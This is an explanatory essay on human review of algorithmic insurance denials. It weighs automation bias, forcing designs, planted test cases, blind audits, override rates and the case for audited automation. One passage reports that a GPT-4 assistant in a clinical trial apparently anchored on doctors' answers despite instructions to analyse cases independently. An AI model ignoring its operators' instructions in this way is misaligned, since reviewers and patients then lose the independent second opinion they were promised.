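Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of the three approaches works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. People with real discretion often use it badly.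 US judges, for example, frequently detained defendants despite algorithmic recommendations to release them.

Green argues that agencies give reviewers a harder job than the one the software took over. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its errors.

Green also argues that a weak oversight rule can do harm. Officials who would otherwise reject an unreliable algorithm may accept it because a person will check the results, and that person takes the blame when the algorithm fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An insurer could discipline a medical director for signing a wrongful denial while keeping the software and the quota that led to it.

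Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Agencies would test the algorithm in experiments with the staff who will use it, publish the results and get public approval. An insurer would do the equivalent by testing a tool with its own medical directors and giving the results to the state regulator.

One objection is that too much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who are not experts in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that five of the studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of it, and four more found none. However, wrong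 suggestions still misled the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who were also doing their own kind of work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice, which may also be true of a doctor with a daily quota.

Green's argument is also weaker when a reviewer knows things the software doesn't. A doctor who reads that a patient fell last night can see that nH Predict's forecast is out of date without being better at forecasting than the software. Green acknowledges that the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many errors, and calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. The ideas Green considers promising include having people decide before they see the software's advice and giving them information without a recommendation.

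### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A medical director could read the record and enter a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. She could then change her decision, and the system would keep both versions. That way, the recommendation can't influence her first decision, and the insurer can count how often she switches from a right decision to a wrong one.

Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

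In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people online to test three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

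| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people did much better on those questions without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing designs probably lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. This could be a worthwhile trade-off for a reviewer of proposed denials, because a wrongful denial usually does more harm than a wrongful approval.

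The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Participants found them more complex than the immediate suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. An insurer that chose its software based on reviewers' preferences might therefore choose the version that protects patients least.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared the two orders, with 70 US doctors using a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterward. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

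Answering first therefore did not improve accuracy. But the trial could hardly show whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. Keeping both answers was still useful, because it showed that doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion. Answering first added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

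The researchers also saw signs that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. They had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it received the case and the answer together and apparently did not follow the instruction. An insurer that wants two independent opinions should run the software before giving it the reviewer's decision.

Other results are less favorable. *Who Does What* cites research suggesting that forcing designs can worsen automation bias in some settings. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) found that controlling the order of case information did not protect against bias when people assessed criminals' risk.

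In claims work, a doctor could still guess what the software found from the fact that a request was referred to her. To make this harder, the insurer could also send her some requests that the software has already approved, without telling her which they are. Those approvals would stand whatever she decided, but the insurer would have to pay for the extra reviews.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

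Software can show reviewers a fact without recommending a decision. For example, it could show that a patient walked 50 feet with two people holding her, without adding that her stay is no longer necessary.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared two ways of showing an AI model's output to 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers trained a language model to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "you should call for police help", and others saw only a flag for risk of violence.

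Without advice, clinicians treated Black and white men about equally. With the biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for a Black man than for a white man. With the biased flags, the odds did not clearly differ by race.

The flags also reduced the effect of good advice. When an unbiased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.7 times as high as when it didn't. With flags, they were 1.6 times as high. If an insurer replaced recommendations with flags, its doctors might repeat fewer of the software's mistakes but also miss some useful warnings.

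A tool that hides its recommendation but shows only the passages against coverage can steer a doctor as firmly as the recommendation would. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that software help people examine several possible answers, because most designs that force people to think before accepting a machine's answer still explain only that answer. In claims review, the software could list the evidence for and against another week of care, with links to the source pages.

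*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites studies in which people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing designs and from explanations without recommendations. These designs may do little for doctors who don't enjoy that effort.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations meant to help reviewers see when the software is wrong often just make it more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though some of the explanations contained serious errors. *Who Does What* reports that explanations have led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are.

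Explanations did help in two experiments described in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. People looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and were given suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most, but partial ones, which left some of the work to the user, also helped. A likely reason is that people could easily check these explanations, for example by adding up the lengths along a path. Few people can check why a model predicts a 17-day stay.

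In coverage decisions, the most useful explanation may be a link to the exact rule and the exact page of the record. The medical director refused the 91-year-old's MRI because six weeks of treatment were missing, but Medicare's rule didn't require them. The director might have noticed this if the rule had been on the same screen.

In the experiment with the meals, showing participants the AI's confidence score when it was unsure made no significant difference. General warnings may be more effective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying fictitious tissue samples, although similar warnings failed in Skitka's flight simulations.

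### Planting test cases

An insurer could also plant recommendations it knows to be wrong among a reviewer's ordinary cases to measure whether she catches mistakes, which the other designs don't measure. Independent doctors would prepare the files and agree on the right answers, and the system would stop any decision on a planted case before a letter went out.

Suppose a good reviewer catches 80% of wrong recommendations and a poor one catches 20%. The insurer plants an odd number of wrong recommendations and passes anyone who catches more than half. The table gives the chance that the good reviewer fails, which equals the chance that the poor one passes.

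| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance of misjudging either reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.0% |
| 13 | 7 | 0.7% |

With five planted errors, for example, the poor reviewer, who catches 20% of errors, passes if she catches three, four or five. The chances are 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1%, 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.6% and 0.2⁵ = 0.03%, which add up to 5.8%. So five planted errors are enough for a first look, and 13 for a decision that affects someone's job. At 15 minutes each, 13 cases take a little over three hours. The insurer would need far more cases, about 50, to tell a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 60% with about the same reliability as the five-case test.

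If the test contains only planted errors, a reviewer who rejects every recommendation will pass, so the insurer also needs to plant cases in which the denial is correct. The planted errors must resemble the software's real mistakes. If they are all glaring, such as a pregnancy test for a man, everyone will pass and the insurer will learn little about whether reviewers catch subtle errors. Reviewers who learn to recognize the test files may read only those with care.

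### Blind second review of a random sample

Planted cases test reviewers, but they don't show how many real patients an insurer wrongly denies. To estimate that number, the insurer can have another doctor decide a random sample of denials without seeing the software's output or the first doctor's decision. The sample includes patients who never appealed, and the insurer can correct the mistakes it finds.

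If 10% of an insurer's denials are wrong, a sample of 250 denials would typically estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 20% one.

The second doctor will make mistakes too. Suppose 25 of the 250 denials are wrong, and she disagrees with 20 of those and with 22 of the 225 correct ones (invented figures). She would be wrong in more than half of her 42 disagreements, so a third doctor has to settle each one.

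A small part of *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* suggests how much a second reviewer can help. Physicians working alone judged 22 of 30 medical questions correctly (73%). When two physicians judged each question and the researchers resolved disagreements, the final judgments were correct for 55 of 60 questions (92%). The two sets contained different questions and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

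### Time, pay and published rates

A minimum review time would prevent decisions made in a second or two, but it can't make reviewers read the claim. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other forcing designs, probably because participants had nothing to look at except the problem. If the timer runs after the recommendation has appeared, a reviewer may just spend the wait on something else, such as email. A minimum time would also do little to help a doctor who sees two billing codes and no medical record.

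Insurers could stop tying reviewers' pay and evaluations to denials, savings or lengths of stay, and judge them partly on planted test cases. The same rule would have to cover their managers, because a manager with a savings target can still pressure salaried doctors through quotas.

Insurers should also make it as easy for reviewers to disagree with an automated decision as to agree with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Some agencies require officials to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before they override an algorithm, a practice that Green wants researchers to evaluate. An insurer could instead ask reviewers for one sentence of reasoning whether they accept or override the decision.

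Publishing override rates would expose an insurer whose doctors never disagree with the software. But if regulators punished low rates, the insurer could raise them by having doctors reverse a few denials of inexpensive claims each week. Green makes a related objection to European guidance that treats constant agreement as a sign of automated decision-making, arguing that if a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should fix it or stop using it. Override and overturn rates would be more informative if published with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the error rate in a blind sample. An insurer could then improve its published record only by making better decisions or by cheating on the tests, so someone outside the company should run the tests.

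### What Mello and colleagues recommend

Mello and colleagues published their proposals in a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs* and a Stanford policy brief in February. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarizes the article. The researchers worry about the pressures on reviewers, and also that tools for predicting a safe discharge rarely have data on whether anyone can help the patient at home.

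In the brief, Mello and colleagues recommend that insurers vet tools before using them and monitor them afterward, applying the strictest scrutiny to any tool that could wrongly indicate that a request doesn't qualify. Insurers should measure more than speed and denial rates, check for bias, update models when coverage policies change, and collect reports of invented facts. Staff need training in the tools' common errors. Regulators should require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what resulted. The researchers doubt that current governance can manage this, since one large insurer has adopted 1,000 AI tools.

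One proposal would have insurers attest that they keep AI summaries and recommended denials away from reviewers of complex requests. This goes further than any of the new state laws. It removes the source of the bias, whereas training only warns reviewers about it. But outsiders would need access to the reviewers' screens or logs to verify the attestation. Without a summary, a tired doctor might also miss something deep in a long file that the summary would have pointed out.

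Mello and colleagues want software to approve clearly allowable requests, and they expect AI to help patients and doctors appeal. But insurers have not published the data that would show whether AI improves decisions. Mello said insurers "complain that they are wrongfully vilified" without sharing information that could support them.

### The case for audited automation

A critic of human review could conclude from this evidence that insurers should stop using it for initial decisions. If reviewers defer to software, their signatures add cost and delay and give patients false comfort. A language model can read 200-page files all week without becoming less thorough. Auditors can run it on 10,000 old files, change one fact and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a doctor. Correcting one error can help every later patient. The insurer could spend the savings on fast appeals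 to doctors with enough time to review them, and it could no longer blame a reviewer for the system's mistakes.

Human inconsistency strengthens this argument. In the insurance test described in *Noise*, professionals priced the same cases very differently. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* found a similar spread among eight clinicians who sorted 30 fictitious patients into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Five of 11 language models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled score of 0.52. However, several models sometimes confused the lowest and highest risk levels, which no clinician did, and an audit that only counted errors would miss that difference.

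Models can also extract facts from records almost as well as doctors. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model looked for about 400 possible signs and symptoms in each of 303 hospital admission notes. Its agreement with a physician was 0.69 on a similar scale, compared with 0.73 between two physicians. Its 99.3% accuracy overstates its performance, because most patients lack most symptoms. The model found about 70% of the symptoms the physician had recorded. If a missed symptom is the reason a patient can't go home, the denial will be wrong.

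The tests closest to coverage decisions are encouraging but narrow. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) warn that language models can invent or contradict details when they interpret medical coverage policies. The researchers, from Portland State University and Optum AI, part of UnitedHealth Group, built a system that finds the relevant policy passages, turns them into explicit facts and rules, and applies the rules with ordinary logic. The system improved a combined measure of false and missed answers by 4.5% and cut the cost of running the model by 44%. They designed it to support human reviewers, who can check each rule.

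*DRAssist* (2025) tested language models on car insurance disputes. In one example, a model found the evidence of fraud too weak to justify an insurer's refusal to pay for a stolen vehicle. Models can therefore decide against insurers, but this one was given an organized list of agreed facts and each side's arguments, and claims files are rarely organized that way.

None of these tests compared a current model with a hurried medical director on the same real coverage requests. Newer models would probably do better than the ones tested, but only that comparison would show whether claimants would be better off.

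Easy appeals matter as much as accurate software. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) assessed 135 letters written by three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The letters scored nearly perfectly for clinical accuracy and for describing earlier treatments, but were weaker on administrative details, which can also lead to a denial. Software that predicts the outcome of appeals could help patients decide which denials to challenge, but *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) warns that it could also wrongly convince a patient that she can't win.

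In an example with invented figures, software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. A nominal reviewer leaves all 100 errors in place, while one who actually checks the claims leaves 30. Auditing the software and removing the reviewer leaves 60. Making appeals easier raises the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal and win from 10% to 50%.

| Arrangement | Wrongful denials at first | Left after hard appeals | Left after easy appeals |
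|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal review | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Audited automation | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Real review | 30 | 27 | 15 |

In this example, audited automation is clearly better than nominal review. With easy appeals, it leaves almost as few wrongful denials as real review with hard appeals. But an insurer could make appeals easy and also keep real reviewers. The patients left without care would still include many who are too ill or confused to appeal. Green criticizes rights to human review after an automated decision because even people in that state have to ask for help after the harm has begun.

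The example also assumes honest audits. An insurer that controls the software can make it stricter for everyone at once, as critics say insurers did with Colossus, so auditors would need to see every change to its settings. In many US states, the law would also have to change before insurers could let software deny care on medical grounds.

Under Green's framework, trustworthy software would make most decisions that need little discretion, such as whether a bill is a duplicate. People would stay in charge of decisions that need a good deal of discretion, such as whether a frail patient is safe at home, even if the software was trustworthy. The software could assist them only as far as rigorous research showed a benefit.

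### Whether a claimant is owed a human hearing

Schwarcz would object to audited automation even if it never made a mistake. In Schwarcz's view, an insurer that lets software deny a claim refuses the policyholder a hearing and breaks an implied promise to be there when she needs it, a promise that makes up much of what insurers advertise.

Schwarcz considers the objection that attitudes are changing, since millions of people confide in chatbots and many feel understood. A study Schwarcz cites found that AI can make people feel heard, though less so when they know it is AI. Schwarcz answers that someone who asks a chatbot for advice stays in charge of her own life, but an insurer that decides her claim exercises power over her.

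This is a serious objection to automated denials, but it applies equally to nominal human review. A doctor who signs a batch of denials in seconds does not hear any claimant's case. Audited automation with a human appeal would at least give a hearing to claimants who ask for one, some of whom now get none.

An insurer could give every claimant a hearing by having an employee call before a denial takes effect. At 15 minutes a call, 1,000 denials would take 250 hours. The employee would need the power to stop the denial, or the call could not change the outcome. Few claimants whose losses fall below the deductible would have much to add, but a patient whose insurer is about to stop paying for her nursing home stay might mention that she lives alone, up two flights of stairs.
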